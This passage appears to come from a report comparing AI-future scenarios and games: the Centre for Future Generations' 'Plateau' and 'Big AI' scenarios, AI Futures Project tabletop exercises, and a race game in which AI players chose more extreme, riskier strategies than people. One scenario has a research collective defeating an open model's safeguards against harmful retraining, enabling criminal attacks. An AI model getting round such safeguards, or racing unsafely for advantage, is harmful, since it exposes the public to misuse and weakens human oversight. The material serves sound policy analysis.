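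In "Plateau", progress is gradual and development is spread out. In one ending, the company FrontierAI trains an enormous model that is only slightly better. Investment collapses, and cheap, useful AI spreads safely. In the other ending, the model is a breakthrough, and four months later an open-weight company, OmniAI, matches it and publishes the weights. OmniAI adds protections against harmful retraining, but a research collective gets past them in December 2027. Criminals then attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China ban the publication of very large models, but OmniAI's model can no longer be recalled. The industry has the same structure in both endings, and the catastrophe happens only if FrontierAI's training run produces a breakthrough.

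In another of the Centre's scenarios, "Big AI", the United States restricts open models after a series of deepfake crises, and a few closed companies take over the market. In one of its endings, those companies control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. The restrictions reduce misuse in this scenario but make a few companies more powerful.

These scenario sets aren't independent evidence about the effects of market structure. The Centre for Future Generations discussed its work with other scenario writers and got informal feedback from existing projects such as *AI 2027*. If the two reach similar conclusions, it may be partly because their writers talked to one another.

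### Tabletop exercises

The AI Futures Project offers to run its war game, or tabletop exercise, for other groups. Players in such games can come up with moves that a single writer would miss. The games also reveal incompatible plans, such as two companies each expecting the other to pause first.

These games can't give the probability of an outcome. The organizers decide how fast AI improves and how hard alignment is, and those choices strongly influence the ending. The players know that nobody will really die or lose a company, and a person playing a superintelligence can't think of plans that only a superintelligence would find. To learn how market structure affects the result, organizers would have to run the same game many times with different players, changing only the number of companies or the size of the lead.

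A much simpler game makes that kind of comparison easier. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has versions for two companies and for more than two. In each round, a company can develop safely, which moves it forward one step at a cost, or unsafely, which moves it one and a half steps and adds to its risk of a setback. After a hidden number of rounds, the company furthest ahead wins the prize and only then learns whether it suffers a setback. AI models played more extreme strategies than people did, and people varied more. Researchers who use AI players to get more runs may therefore get a misleading picture of what human executives would do. The AI players' choices might be a better guide to companies that let AI advise them on how fast to go.
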